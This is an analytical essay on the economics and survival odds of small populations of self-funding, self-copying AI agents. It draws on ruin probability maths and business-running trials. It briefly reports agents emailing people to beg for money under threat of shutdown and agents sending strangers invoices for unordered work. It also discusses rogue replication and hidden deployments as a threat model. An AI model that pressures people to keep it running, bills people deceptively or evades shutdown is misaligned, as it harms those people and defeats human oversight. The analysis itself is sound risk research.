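# Whether Thin Profit Margins Sustain a Small Population of AI Agents or Drive It to Extinction

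## What a self-funding agent population is and what it needs to persist

A self-funding agent is an AI system that pays its running costs out of its own earnings. AI agents are programs, usually built around a large language model, that browse the web, write and run code and use online services over many steps without a person approving each one. Usually a company or a hobbyist pays an agent's running costs, and the agent stops when the payments stop. A self-funding agent holds its own money, often in a cryptocurrency wallet, sells something such as freelance work or software, and buys its computing with the proceeds. If it also starts copies of itself when it has money to spare, the agents can form a population that grows, settles at some size or dies out.

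Experimenters have already built several parts of a self-funding agent population. Conway, a project that rents servers to agents, publishes an open-source agent template called the Automaton. According to the cryptocurrency outlet Bankless, the Automaton checks its wallet balance alongside its tasks, economises when the balance runs low and stops when the balance reaches zero. Spore.fun, an experiment that *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes, adds reproduction by letting an agent have two "child" agents once its market valuation passes a set threshold. That valuation reflects what traders will pay for a stake in the agent, not what customers pay for its work, so births on Spore.fun are weak evidence that agents can fund copies by earning. Earnings can be tiny. *OpenLife* (2026) reports an experiment in which the first income an agent made outside any assigned task was $5, on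 day 85.

An agent with a wallet can trade and pay without a person approving each transaction, but whoever administers its servers can still switch it off. For this reason, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists the belief that a wallet makes an agent independent as a common misconception.

Suppose an agent takes in $21 on an average day and spends $20. Its surplus, written m, is its average daily income minus its average daily running cost, or $1. Its margin is the surplus as a percentage of running cost, or 5%. Its reserve, written F, is the money it holds. A reserve of $600 gives the agent a runway of 30 days, meaning that it could cover its running costs for 30 days with no income. A 5% margin is thin because 30 days without income would use up what the agent saves in 600 average days.

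### Births, deaths and lineages

Software is easy to copy, so it matters what counts as a new member of the population. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models agents that spread by breaking into computers, but its way of counting applies equally to agents that fund themselves. A population gains a member only when an additional system starts working and can help add more. Copying a model's files, renting a server, or moving a running agent to another machine does not add a member. A controller and its internal subagents count as one member if they act as one system.

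For self-funding agents, a birth occurs when one agent starts and pays for an additional working agent. If a person starts and funds the new agent, it is an outside launch, which makes the population larger but is not evidence that the population can replace its own losses.

An agent can die of insolvency, when its reserve reaches zero, or of account loss, when a ban, a theft or a technical failure suddenly ends it while it is still solvent. The daily chance of account loss is d. An agent with d at 0.2% would last 500 days on average if nothing else killed it. A larger reserve protects against insolvency but not against account loss, because the reserve is lost too.

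An agent's death is also less final than an organism's, since somebody can refill its empty wallet and restart the program. Some agents appear to ask for this help. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, reported a stream of emails in which AI agents begged for $20 and warned that they would otherwise be shut down. An agent that survives on such gifts depends on outside support, regardless of its balance.

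A lineage is an agent together with all its copies and their copies. It can outlive all its members, so whether a population survives is a separate question from whether any particular agent in it does. How closely the two are linked depends partly on who holds the money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) outlines several arrangements. If each copy has its own wallet, one can run out of money while the others keep running. If they all share one, a lucky agent's earnings can support an unlucky agent, but the copies also run out of money together, and the developer can stop them all by withdrawing the funds.

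### The break-even condition and the copying condition

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues described a "self-sovereign agent", which goes further than a self-funding agent because it also survives the loss of any one host and adapts when conditions change. They set out four levels leading to it. A Level 1 agent can use tools, but a sponsor pays for it and can shut it down at any time. A Level 2 agent covers its own costs but still runs on one host or account, and closing that ends the agent however much money it has. A Level 3 agent copies itself across hosts, so its lineage can persist after any one copy is lost. A Level 4 agent can also revise its own strategies, tools and code. The question of whether a population survives first arises at Level 3, and it assumes that the agents can already cover their own costs, as at Level 2.

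The test for Level 2 is a break-even condition. Over some chosen period, such as a day or a week, expected revenue must at least equal operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is revenue, and E[R] is its expected value, the average over the period's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. C_inf is the cost of inference, or running the model. C_tool covers external tools and paid interfaces, C_cloud covers servers and storage, and C_tx covers transaction fees. C_retry is the money wasted on failures and repeated attempts. It may matter a good deal for a marginal agent, since a failed job brings in no revenue and still adds to costs. The condition means that the surplus m is not negative.

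The test for Level 3 compares two rates:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which the agents bring viable new copies into operation, and λ_takedown is the rate at which others take agents down. Qu and colleagues have platforms and shutdowns in mind. For a population with thin margins, the right-hand side must also include insolvency. Otherwise the population could pass the test while its members went broke.

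The two conditions are also linked, because copies cost money. If the agent with a surplus of $1 a day gives each new copy a reserve of $600, it needs 600 days on average to save for one copy. Births then run at about 0.17% of the population per day. If account loss removes 0.2% per day, deaths exceed births and the population shrinks, even though every agent in it is profitable on average.

Crawley and Tanaka make the same comparison in the form of a growth equation. In their simplest case, without collaboration, each of N agents tries to add new ones during an interval of length τ. An attempt succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of the existing agents is lost in the same interval. Then

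τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The expected population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and declines if q is smaller. With κ at 1 and μ at 20%, one attempt in five has to succeed to replace the losses. Growth continues exponentially because the equation leaves out scarcity; Crawley and Tanaka note that κ would have to depend on N if resources ran short. A population can settle at a steady size only if each agent does worse as numbers rise, for instance because more agents compete for the same customers. Its equilibrium size is the size it then tends to return to after a small disturbance.

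### Why a population can break even and still die out

Expected revenue, the two rates, and N in the growth equation are all averages. N can equal 0.4, for example, even though a real population has a whole number of agents. These averages describe a very large population well, but they can be badly misleading about a small population or any single agent.

For example, a thousand players start a coin-tossing game with $1 each. In every round, each player tosses a fair coin, winning $1 on heads and losing $1 on tails. A player who reaches zero is out for good. Because the coin is fair, the expected holding per player stays at $1 for ever, counting those who are out as holding zero. The expected results are as follows.

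| Rounds played | Players still in | Average held by those still in | Average over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 10 | 246 | $4.06 | $1.00 |
| 100 | 80 | $12.56 | $1.00 |
| 1,000 | 25 | $39.64 | $1.00 |

The average holds because fewer and fewer lucky players have more and more of the money. The typical player goes broke almost at once, and if the game goes on long enough, everyone does and the actual average falls to zero. The expected value stays at $1 only because it includes rare runs in which someone is still playing with a fortune.

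Each toss represents a day's trading after costs, and each player represents an agent whose income equals its costs on average. These agents just meet the break-even condition, yet they all eventually become insolvent. A larger reserve delays insolvency considerably but can't prevent it when the average surplus is zero. Players who start with $10 take about 10,000 rounds, instead of 100, to fall to the same 80 survivors. An agent has some chance of never going broke only if its average surplus is positive, and that chance depends on the size of its reserve and how much its income varies from day to day.

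Copying does not prevent a break-even population from dying out either. If any player who reaches $2 gives $1 to a new player, each toss is equally likely to remove a player or turn one into two, so the expected number of players stays constant. Yet on average, half of the original thousand lineages end in the first round, five eighths have ended by the second, and about 70% by the third. Eventually they all end. Raising the birth rate slightly above the death rate, as the copying condition requires, gives a lineage some chance of lasting, but the founder can still die before it makes a copy.

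Qu and colleagues recognise that an agent must keep reserves to absorb variance and failures, but neither of their inequalities includes a reserve. The omission matters most for their reply to sceptics who doubt that agents can support themselves. They argue that profit in a narrow line of work or in intermittent periods would suffice. Intermittent profit suffices only if the agent's reserve outlasts the gaps between good periods. An agent with reserves for 30 days cannot survive a 40-day gap, even if it would have made a profit over the year.

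The gap between average and typical outcomes can be even wider when an agent stakes its whole reserve, as a trading agent might. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) repeats an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each toss multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss multiply wealth by 0.9, a fall of about 5% a round. If a player starts with $100, expected wealth after 20 rounds is about $265, but a player with ten wins and ten losses has about $35. An agent that does freelance jobs to cover a fixed daily bill is closer to the $1 game than to this one.

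Peters and Murray Gell-Mann explain in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) when an expected value describes what happens over time. The quantity must have a constant expected value, and its average along a single history must converge to that value with probability one. An agent's daily surplus might pass this test if the agent could keep trading through any run of bad days. It fails if the agent can become insolvent, because an insolvent agent stops trading and misses the good days that would have balanced the bad ones.

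### Where the question comes from

Concern about AI agents that earn money and copy themselves first centred on large populations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines rogue replication as agents gaining the ability to copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, producing a self-sustaining population that outlives its original task and runs without authorisation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI systems, published an analysis of this threat in November 2024 and found no decisive obstacle to such a population becoming large.

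METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust, and it expected the plausible robustness to increase substantially within months. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Agents hidden inside a company can run on its computers at its expense, so their survival depends on whether they are detected and hardly at all on profit margins. METR's findings therefore leave the 2024 analysis of self-funded populations largely unchanged.

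Less research has examined small populations that barely cover their bills. Crawley and Tanaka ask what makes a population start growing rapidly. Qu and colleagues ask whether self-supporting agents are feasible, and argue that even a few could matter, as early malware did. Neither group calculates how long a few barely solvent agents would last, and averages are least reliable for populations that small.

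Answering that starts with the single agent. How large is its profit margin after all costs, and how likely is it to run out of money? Does a lineage of copies survive when some of its members fail, and how much does that depend on the rule for when to copy? What happens when one event hits many agents at once? Is there a size below which the population declines, and at what size does crowding stop its growth? How long would a small equilibrium last before chance ended it? How can an observer tell a population that supports itself from one that people keep going?

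## Measuring the profit margin of a single agent

Calculating an agent's profit margin requires daily records of what customers paid it and what it spent, but published results rarely include both. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues named the lack of tests that measure revenue and operating cost together as one obstacle to judging whether agents can support themselves. Several later tests provide both figures or enough data to calculate them.

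### What belongs in the accounts

An agent has fixed costs, which continue whether or not it has any work, and variable costs, which come with each job. Server rent is fixed, and so are the few model calls an agent needs just to wake up and check its messages. Model calls for doing a job, advertising, payment fees and refunds are variable. The surplus is then

m = n(pv − c) − f

where f is the fixed cost per day, n is the number of jobs the agent attempts per day, c is the variable cost of one attempt, v is the price of a job, and p is the share of attempts that a customer accepts and pays for.

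Suppose an agent has fixed costs of $4 a day, spends $3 on each attempt at a job, and earns $20 for the one attempt in four that customers accept. An attempt brings in $5 on average, so it contributes $2 towards the fixed costs. The agent breaks even at two attempts a day. With a third, it makes a surplus of $2 on costs of $13, a margin of 15% over costs. If customers accepted only one attempt in ten, the agent would lose an average of $1 on each attempt, and finding more work would bankrupt it faster.

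Fixed costs can be surprisingly large. The first agent in *OpenLife* initially woke every five minutes, dozens of times a night, at a few cents a time. Most of its daily budget went on waking up and going back to sleep. Lengthening the interval fixed this.

For agents that trade, the survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) estimates the yearly model cost as trading days times decisions per day times cost per decision. This estimate doesn't depend on how much money the agent trades with, so the cost is a larger share of a small trader's capital. An agent that makes 24 decisions a day at 5 cents each, every day of the year, spends $438. To cover that, it needs a return of 1% if it has $43,800 to invest, but 146% if it has $300.

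Set-up costs belong in a separate column, since an agent pays them once and a copy may have to pay them again. In spring 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by letting them run businesses, put a Gemini-based agent in charge of a Stockholm café. After about four weeks the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 (Landymore, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, 2026). Andon Labs hoped that set-up costs explained the gap. Some of the spending plainly was for set-up, but the agent also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that nothing on the menu used. An agent that forgets its past orders will keep making such purchases.

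Income should include only what customers paid, not gifts, free computing credits, allowances from the maker or anything the agent paid itself. Unpaid human help is also a subsidy. An agent that earns $70 a week and relies on a volunteer for an hour of repairs each week would make a loss if it had to hire that person.

The accounts should also show how much income varies from day to day, because an agent's chance of staying solvent depends on that too. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked a shop-keeping agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. An average over ordinary weeks would leave out rare large losses like these and overstate what such a shop earns.

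Finally, the sample has to include agents that have already died, because a survey of only the running agents would overstate the margin. In the fair coin game described earlier, the 80 players left after 100 rounds had gained an average of $11.56. Someone who surveyed only those players would conclude that the game paid about 12 cents a round, when its average payoff was zero.

### Agents that had to find their own income

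OpenLife, run by a group of artificial-life researchers in Japan, is the longest of the trials described here. Six agents ran for about twelve weeks from late March 2026. Two used Claude Sonnet 4.6, two Gemini 3.1 Pro, one GPT-5.4, and one a small model on a local computer. They had no assigned task; the researchers designed them around staying in operation. They began with a fixed balance of $600 and were to run until it was gone. None earned enough to keep going, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day.

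The $5 sale on day 85 was for a book of essays that one agent had listed about six days earlier. It would have covered a third of one day's allowance. Humans had created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for, so the agent did not earn the $5 entirely on its own.

The researchers attribute the shortfall to two causes. The software was not yet good enough at sustained, self-directed work, and an agent has almost no way to earn money online because registration for most services is designed for human users. They think the first problem shrank during the trial as the software improved, while the second remained. The trial can't establish how much each contributed, because it had no comparison group and the researchers kept changing the system as it ran.

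Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) reports a shorter and more commercial test. Seven leading models each had $300 in a bank account, an unlocked computer, email and payment processing, and were told to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors, but had no revenue apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. Two agents also sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work nobody had ordered. Bottleneck Labs voided these invoices, but counting them as income would have shown a large profit.

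The agents spent about $360 from their bank accounts. Their model calls cost about $2,800 more, which was not charged to those accounts. Per agent, that is roughly $133 a day for the model and $17 for everything else. If an agent had paid for its own model, $300 would have lasted about two days. Bottleneck Labs stopped the two invoicing agents early, so the true daily cost was probably a little higher.

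The three-day test is fairly good evidence that these agents, taken together, were far from covering their costs in that time. If each agent makes sales at random at an average rate of r a day, the chance of seeing no sale in 21 agent-days (seven agents for three days) is e^(−21r), which is 5% when r is about 0.14, or one sale a week. The agents' largest invoice was for $599. One sale a week at that price would bring in about $86 a day, well short of the $150 an agent spent.

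Three days of results are poor evidence of what the agents would have earned later. A business that new has no reviews or returning customers, and OpenLife's only sale came almost twelve weeks after a 72-hour run would have ended. Three days is also too short to show much about how income varies. Starting with an existing product did not help in the one case Bottleneck Labs tried. In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent took over a working phone app with 61 users. After 24 hours the app had 66 users, no new revenue and a loss of $447. Only about $100 of that came out of its accounts, so most of the rest was presumably model costs.

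Agents can make sales quickly if they buy advertising. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three of the strongest public models each started five businesses, each with $1,000, a bank account, payment processing and web hosting. All 15 businesses lost between $18 and $503. Together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. Faisal (2026) gives further details in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, and his totals match Andon Labs' figures.

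Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales. Its revenue of $698 and losses of $1,013 imply spending of about $1,711, so it earned back 41 cents of every dollar it spent. It turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into purchases, while Faisal puts the typical rate for human-run businesses at about 4%. At a 4% rate, the same clicks would have brought in roughly $1,640, which is close to break-even before model costs.

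GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, $89 per business, because it advertised little and sold nothing. That limited its losses over 77 hours, but a self-funding agent with no sales would eventually spend its whole reserve on fixed costs.

### Agents that are handed the work

OpenLife reports that a model that competently solves the problems it is given is much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep it running. Tests that give agents paid work therefore leave out a hard part of earning a living, finding that work, but they provide the best evidence that agents might be close to breaking even.

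The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's work. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores for three newer models, the best of which completed 15.8% of projects acceptably. Together the projects are worth $144,000 according to The Decoder, or $600 each on average. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same results, gives the most that each agent could spend on a project. With these figures it is possible to compare pay with cost:

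| Model | Projects completed acceptably | Average pay per attempt, at $600 a project | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |

If both models spent the full limit on every attempt, Opus 4.8 would break even and Fable 5 would lose $55 per attempt. But the limits are maximums, and if Fable 5 spent an average of $80 per project, its margin would be about 18%. An agent could also improve its margin by taking only the kinds of work it is good at. At $150 per attempt, it would need to succeed one time in four to break even.

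Other considerations suggest that the table overstates how profitable the agents would be. The median project took a human 11.5 hours and the mean was 28.9, so a few long projects raise the average, and an agent that succeeds mainly at small jobs would earn less than $600 for each. The agents also had access to an expensive graphics processor that a self-funding agent would have to rent. Finally, clients kept hiring them however often they failed, whereas a real freelancer whose clients rejected five jobs in six would soon have no clients.

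The top score on the index was 2.5% at launch in October 2025 and rose more than sixfold in under nine months. At $600 a project, an agent scoring 2.5% would have earned an average of $15 per attempt. Early losses are therefore a poor guide to what later models will earn. Higher scores do not guarantee profits either, because competitors can use the same models and may drive prices down.

Simulated businesses are easier still to run at a profit, since the simulation supplies the customers. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), models run a coffee roaster and trade with other agents, and whether the roaster makes money can depend on which model runs it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned a net income of $15,900 with a gross margin of 52%, so about half of its revenue was left after paying for the goods. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sold about as much as Sonnet, but with gross margins of 24% and 18%. Gemini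 3.8 Flash had a gross margin of 8% and lost money. Three of the eight models did worse than a simple rule-based trader.

Accounting for the cost of running each model can also change which one looks best. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, each managing 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. Four of the five did worse than a rule-based stock controller, and dividing returns by the cost of model calls changed the models' ranking. A self-funding agent should use the model that leaves it with the most money, which may not be the most capable one.

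None of these tests documents an agent that made a steady profit from real customers after paying for its own model. That is weak evidence that no such agent exists, since its owner would have good reason to keep it secret. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that costs about $1 an hour to run. An agent that earned that much while running that model all week would spend $168 and make a profit of $32, or 19% of its costs. But the two figures come from different systems, and the earnings cover only one week.

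Models also appear useful but unreliable in tests of ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. An agent could still make a profit, since freelance clients may accept a lower standard than employers would, but the result suggests that an agent working alone will have to cover the cost of many rejected jobs.

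### When an agent might be able to afford itself

One way to estimate when agents will be able to support themselves starts from the length of the tasks they can complete. Let L be the time a skilled person needs for a task, and T the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. Its chance of success is then

P = 2^(−(L/T)^b)

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a version with b equal to 1, in which an agent is equally likely to fail at every point in a task. Gus Hamilton's reanalysis found that values between 0.6 and 0.9 fit recent models about as well. With b below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, so it has a better chance of finishing long tasks than it would with b equal to 1.

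In METR's data on software tasks, T was up to about five hours for the best agents in early 2026 and was doubling about every seven months. On that trend, T reaches 40 hours around November 2027. Suppose the agent needs 80 model calls, at 22 cents each, for every hour the job would take a person. A 40-hour job then costs $704 to attempt and, because half the attempts fail, $1,408 per success. A person who charges $150 an hour would charge $6,000 for the job. An agent that could charge the same would have a margin of over 300%.

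On these assumptions, the hard part is getting started. If setting up a freelance business is a 160-hour task and b is 0.7, an agent with a T of 40 hours succeeds 16% of the time. Ten independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. This is the basis for expecting self-supporting agents from about late 2027.

The arithmetic is right, but several assumptions are doubtful. The same formula gives a large profit in early 2026, when T was about five hours. A five-hour job would have cost $176 per success and sold for $750, but agents in real trials that year earned far less. Difficulty setting up a business may not explain the gap. By the argument's estimate, the chance of doing so is below 1% even with T at 10 hours, yet Andon Labs' agents opened 15 businesses within 77 hours, though with banking, payments and hosting supplied. They mostly lacked customers, and the formula has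 no term for finding them. It also assumes that people will pay an unknown agent the full human rate.

Task length may also be the wrong measure outside software. 新智元 reports that longer programming tasks tend to be harder for AI, but that this pattern did not hold on the Remote Labor Index. If so, an agent's T for programming is a poor predictor of its income from animation or architectural drawing.

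If all ten attempts at starting a business fail for the same reason, such as a lack of buyers, making ten attempts is hardly better than making one. Each attempt also costs about $2,800 at 22 cents a call, so an agent with a few hundred dollars would need somebody else to pay for even the first.

Checking the work also costs money. If a person spends eight hours reviewing each attempt at a 40-hour job, the cost per success rises from $1,408 to $3,808. Using a second AI costs less but lets more bad work through. If half of an agent's attempts succeed and the checker catches 45% of the failures, about two in three of the jobs the agent delivers will be good. At Fable 5's success rate on the Remote Labor Index, the same checker would leave one good job in four. According to 新智元, when the Center for AI Safety tried automated judges on the index, the judges scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too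 high, so at least two thirds of the work they passed was unacceptable.

The estimated date could still be too late, because T may double faster than every seven months, b may fall, or a person may provide the starting money and the first customers. The calculation is more useful for estimating what a job costs an agent than for predicting what the agent will earn.

### An invented agent for the worked examples

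No trial so far provides a long record of a real agent's daily income, so the worked examples from here on use an invented agent with illustrative figures. It costs $10 a day to run, earns $10.50 a day on average, and holds a reserve of $300. Its daily income varies around that average with a standard deviation of $20.

The agent is a half-size version of the earlier one that cost $20 a day. It costs $10 a day to run, far less than the Bottleneck Labs agents and closer to the OpenLife allowance. Its surplus is only 50 cents a day, but it has the same 5% margin and 30-day runway, so it also needs 600 days on average to save a second reserve. Its daily income has a standard deviation of $20, which is large next to the average of $10.50, but irregular work easily produces that much variation. An agent that earned about $48 on two days in nine and nothing on the others would have roughly this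 average and spread. For simplicity, the whole $10 is a fixed cost, and one day's income does not depend on the previous day's.

Even with perfect accounts, a margin this thin is very hard to measure. The average daily surplus over n days has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of 20/√n dollars, which is $3.65 after 30 days. With a true surplus of 50 cents a day, the 30-day average would usually fall between −$6.80 and $7.80. It would take 6,400 days of accounts, or more than 17 years, for 50 cents to equal two standard errors.

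A hundred such agents would provide 6,400 days of accounts in 64 days. The observer would have to include those that went broke, and the agents' incomes would have to vary independently. If they all sold through the same website and it had a bad month, their accounts would be little more informative than a single agent's.

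## Calculating the chance that one agent runs out of money

The invented agent earns an average surplus of 50 cents a day, but its income typically swings by $20 from one day to the next. Whether it stays solvent depends on how both figures compare with the $300 it holds. One formula combines all three into a ruin probability, the chance that the agent ever becomes insolvent:

ruin probability = e^(−2mF/s²)

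Here m is the surplus, F the reserve, s the standard deviation of daily income, and e about 2.718. For the invented agent, 2mF/s² is 2 × 0.50 × 300 / 400, or 0.75. Its chance of running out of money is therefore e^(−0.75), or about 47%, even though it makes a profit on average and starts with a month's costs in reserve.

### Deriving the formula

The formula treats the reserve as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes by a random amount each day, the average change is always m, and no day's change depends on earlier ones. In the simplest example, the reserve either rises or falls by $20 each day. For the average change to be 50 cents, the chance of a rise, p, must be 51.25%, and the chance of a fall, q, must be 48.75%.

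Let r be the chance that the reserve ever drops $20 below its present level. It may drop on the first day, with probability q. Otherwise it rises on the first day, with probability p, and must then fall two steps, one to get back to where it started and another to get below. Each of those falls has probability r, so

r = q + pr²

This equation has two solutions, r = 1 and r = q/p. If p is larger than q, the reserve rises in the long run, so it isn't certain to ever fall a step below its current level. That rules out r = 1, so r must be q/p, which is 0.951 for the invented agent. Losing $300 takes 15 falls of $20, so the chance of losing that much is 0.951^15, or about 47%.

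To get the general formula, let each step be s dollars. The ratio q/p is then (1 − m/s)/(1 + m/s), which is very close to e^(−2m/s) when m is small compared with s. The reserve equals F/s steps, and raising e^(−2m/s) to the power F/s gives e^(−2mF/s²). If p is no greater than q, r must be 1, so an agent with no surplus is certain to go broke eventually.

This is the gambler's ruin problem, which Blaise Pascal put to Pierre de Fermat in 1656. Filip Lundberg in 1903, and Harald Cramér in the 1930s, studied an insurance version, in which a company collects premiums steadily and pays claims at random. In their theory the ruin probability is at most e^(−RF), where X is one day's surplus and R is the positive number that makes the average of e^(−RX) equal to 1 (Lundberg's equation). If X follows a normal distribution, R is exactly 2m/s². A self-funding agent has steady costs and irregular income,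 the reverse of an insurer, but Lundberg's equation still applies and is useful when income is far from normally distributed.

Since the surplus and the reserve enter the formula only as a product, doubling one does exactly as much as doubling the other:

| Margin | Reserve of $150 | Reserve of $300 | Reserve of $600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 69% | 47% | 22% |
| 10% | 47% | 22% | 5% |
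| 20% | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |

Steadier income helps even more, because s is squared. If the agent halved its daily swings to $10, its ruin probability would fall from 47% to 5%. Quadrupling the reserve would have the same effect. A regular customer could therefore be worth more to a thin-margin agent than a somewhat higher price.

An observer who has to estimate m from an agent's accounts can't use the formula with much confidence. After a full year, the example agent's measured surplus would usually be between −$1.60 and $2.60 a day. The formula gives certain ruin at the lower value and a 2% chance of ruin at the higher one.

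### How long insolvency takes

At a margin of zero, the median time to insolvency is F²/(0.455s²), or about 495 days for a $300 reserve. (The 0.455 is 0.674 squared, and the top quarter of a normal distribution lies more than 0.674 standard deviations above the mean.) Every such agent eventually goes broke, but the mean time to insolvency is infinite.

The mean lifetime of break-even agents is infinite because the number of survivors shrinks so slowly. About 20% of these agents would still be solvent after ten years, and 2% after a thousand. Making the period four times longer halves the share that survives it, but those survivors have lived four times as long, so they add twice as much to the average. This contribution grows without limit as the period lengthens. Any mean lifetime quoted for these agents therefore depends mostly on when the counting stopped.

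Agents with a 5% margin tend to fail fairly early or not at all. Among the 47% that go broke, the average time to insolvency is F/m, or 600 days, but half of them go broke within about 270 days. The agents that survive build up a reserve that makes failure less and less likely, provided they keep it. An agent that spends its savings on copies of itself goes back to a small reserve and faces the early risk again.

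### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula overestimates the chance of running out of money when an agent receives rare large payments. Suppose an agent's ordinary work falls 50 cents a day short of its costs, but about once in 400 days a client pays it $400. Its average daily surplus is 50 cents and its standard deviation is $20, the same as before, so the formula still gives 47%. Lundberg's equation gives 30%, because nearly all the variation comes from the large payments and the reserve can cover the daily shortfall for 600 days without one. Someone who watched this agent for 200 days would have a 61% chance of seeing no large payment, in which case they would conclude that the agent was bound to fail.

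Leaving out rare large losses is more dangerous. Suppose an agent makes a steady $1.50 a day but loses $400 about once in 400 days, perhaps to a fraudulent customer. Its average daily profit is again 50 cents, with a standard deviation of $20. With a $300 reserve, its true ruin probability is 45%, close to the formula's answer, but with $1,200 it is 8%, while the formula gives 5%. The error is much larger if the accounts cover a period with no such loss, because they would then show a steady profit with no variation, and the formula would give a zero chance of ruin.

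The formula underestimates the chance of ruin when income comes in runs of good and bad days. If one day's income has a correlation of 0.5 with the next day's, and the correlation halves with each further day, the variance of income over a long period is three times what it would be if the days were independent. The invented agent's ruin probability then rises from 47% to about 78%. An observer can correct for this by dividing the standard deviation of monthly totals by the square root of 30 and using the result as the daily standard deviation in the formula. Runs seem likely in practice, since a good review brings in several customers and a change in a website's search ranking can cut off many at once.

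The effect of monthly bills depends on when the agent pays them. If it owes $300 at the end of each month, it can survive a bad fortnight that would bankrupt it under daily billing, and its ruin probability falls to about 40%. If it must pay $300 in advance, it spends its whole reserve on the first day and then has 30 days to earn the next $300. It can expect to earn $315, give or take $110, so it fails at the second bill about 45% of the time, and later bills add to the risk.

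### Adding account loss

Suppose the agent also has a constant daily chance d of losing its account. Its chance of still having the account after n days is (1 − d)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Any single agent will therefore eventually die, whatever its margin, and a higher margin can only change how and when it dies.

The coin-toss argument needs one change. On each day, the agent must first keep its account, which it does with probability 1 − d:

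r = (1 − d)(q + pr²)

Now r is the chance that the reserve falls one step before account loss ends the agent. With d at the illustrative 0.2% a day, r drops from 0.951 to 0.911, and the chance of insolvency is 0.911 to the power of 15, or 25%. The other 75% of agents die solvent. For an agent with a $300 reserve, the results at different margins are:

| Margin | Ever insolvent, if d is zero | Insolvent before account loss, if d is 0.2% | Mean life, if d is 0.2% |
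|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 39% | 306 days |
| 5% | 47% | 25% | 376 days |
| 10% | 22% | 14% | 430 days |
| 20% | 5% | 4% | 481 days |

The mean life at zero margin is now finite, because account loss removes the few agents that would have lasted for centuries. Margins also matter less than before. Raising the margin from 5% to 20% adds 105 days to the mean life, while halving the rate of account loss at a 5% margin would add about 305 days.

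Doubling the reserve to $600 at a 5% margin would lengthen the agent's mean life from 376 to 469 days. But it would also double the money the agent loses when it loses its account, a cost of saving that the basic formula did not include.

### Cutting costs when money is short

So far the agent has spent the same amount every day, whatever its balance. Conway Research's agent template, *Automaton*, instead reduces an agent's spending as its balance falls. At the "normal" level, the agent uses a frontier model and wakes often. At "low_compute", it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops nonessential tasks. At "critical", it runs the model as little as possible and looks for any source of revenue. At "dead", the balance is zero and the agent stops.

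An agent that cuts its running costs spends its reserve more slowly, but a cheaper model that checks for work less often will probably earn less too. Suppose the invented agent switches to a lower level at $100, where it costs $5 a day to run instead of $10. Its chance of ever falling from $300 to $100 is still 61%, because it switches only after that fall. Without the switch, an agent that has reached $100 has a 78% chance of going broke, and multiplying the two chances gives the original 47%.

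If income at the lower level falls only to $7 a day, the surplus there is $2 and the overall ruin probability drops to 42%. If income falls to $4, the agent loses $1 a day at the lower level and the probability rises to 51%. Both figures assume that daily income still varies by $20. If the cheaper model can't earn anything, every agent that reaches $100 fails, and the probability is 61%. With no income, an agent uses up its last $100 in 20 days at the lower level, compared with 10 at the normal level.

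Taking fewer jobs doesn't help either. If an agent takes half as many jobs at the same price and halves all its costs, m and s² both halve, so the ruin probability stays the same and insolvency takes twice as long. If the agent instead takes the same number of jobs, each with half the pay and half the cost, m and s both halve. The ruin probability then falls, because the same reserve is twice as large relative to the daily swings in profit.

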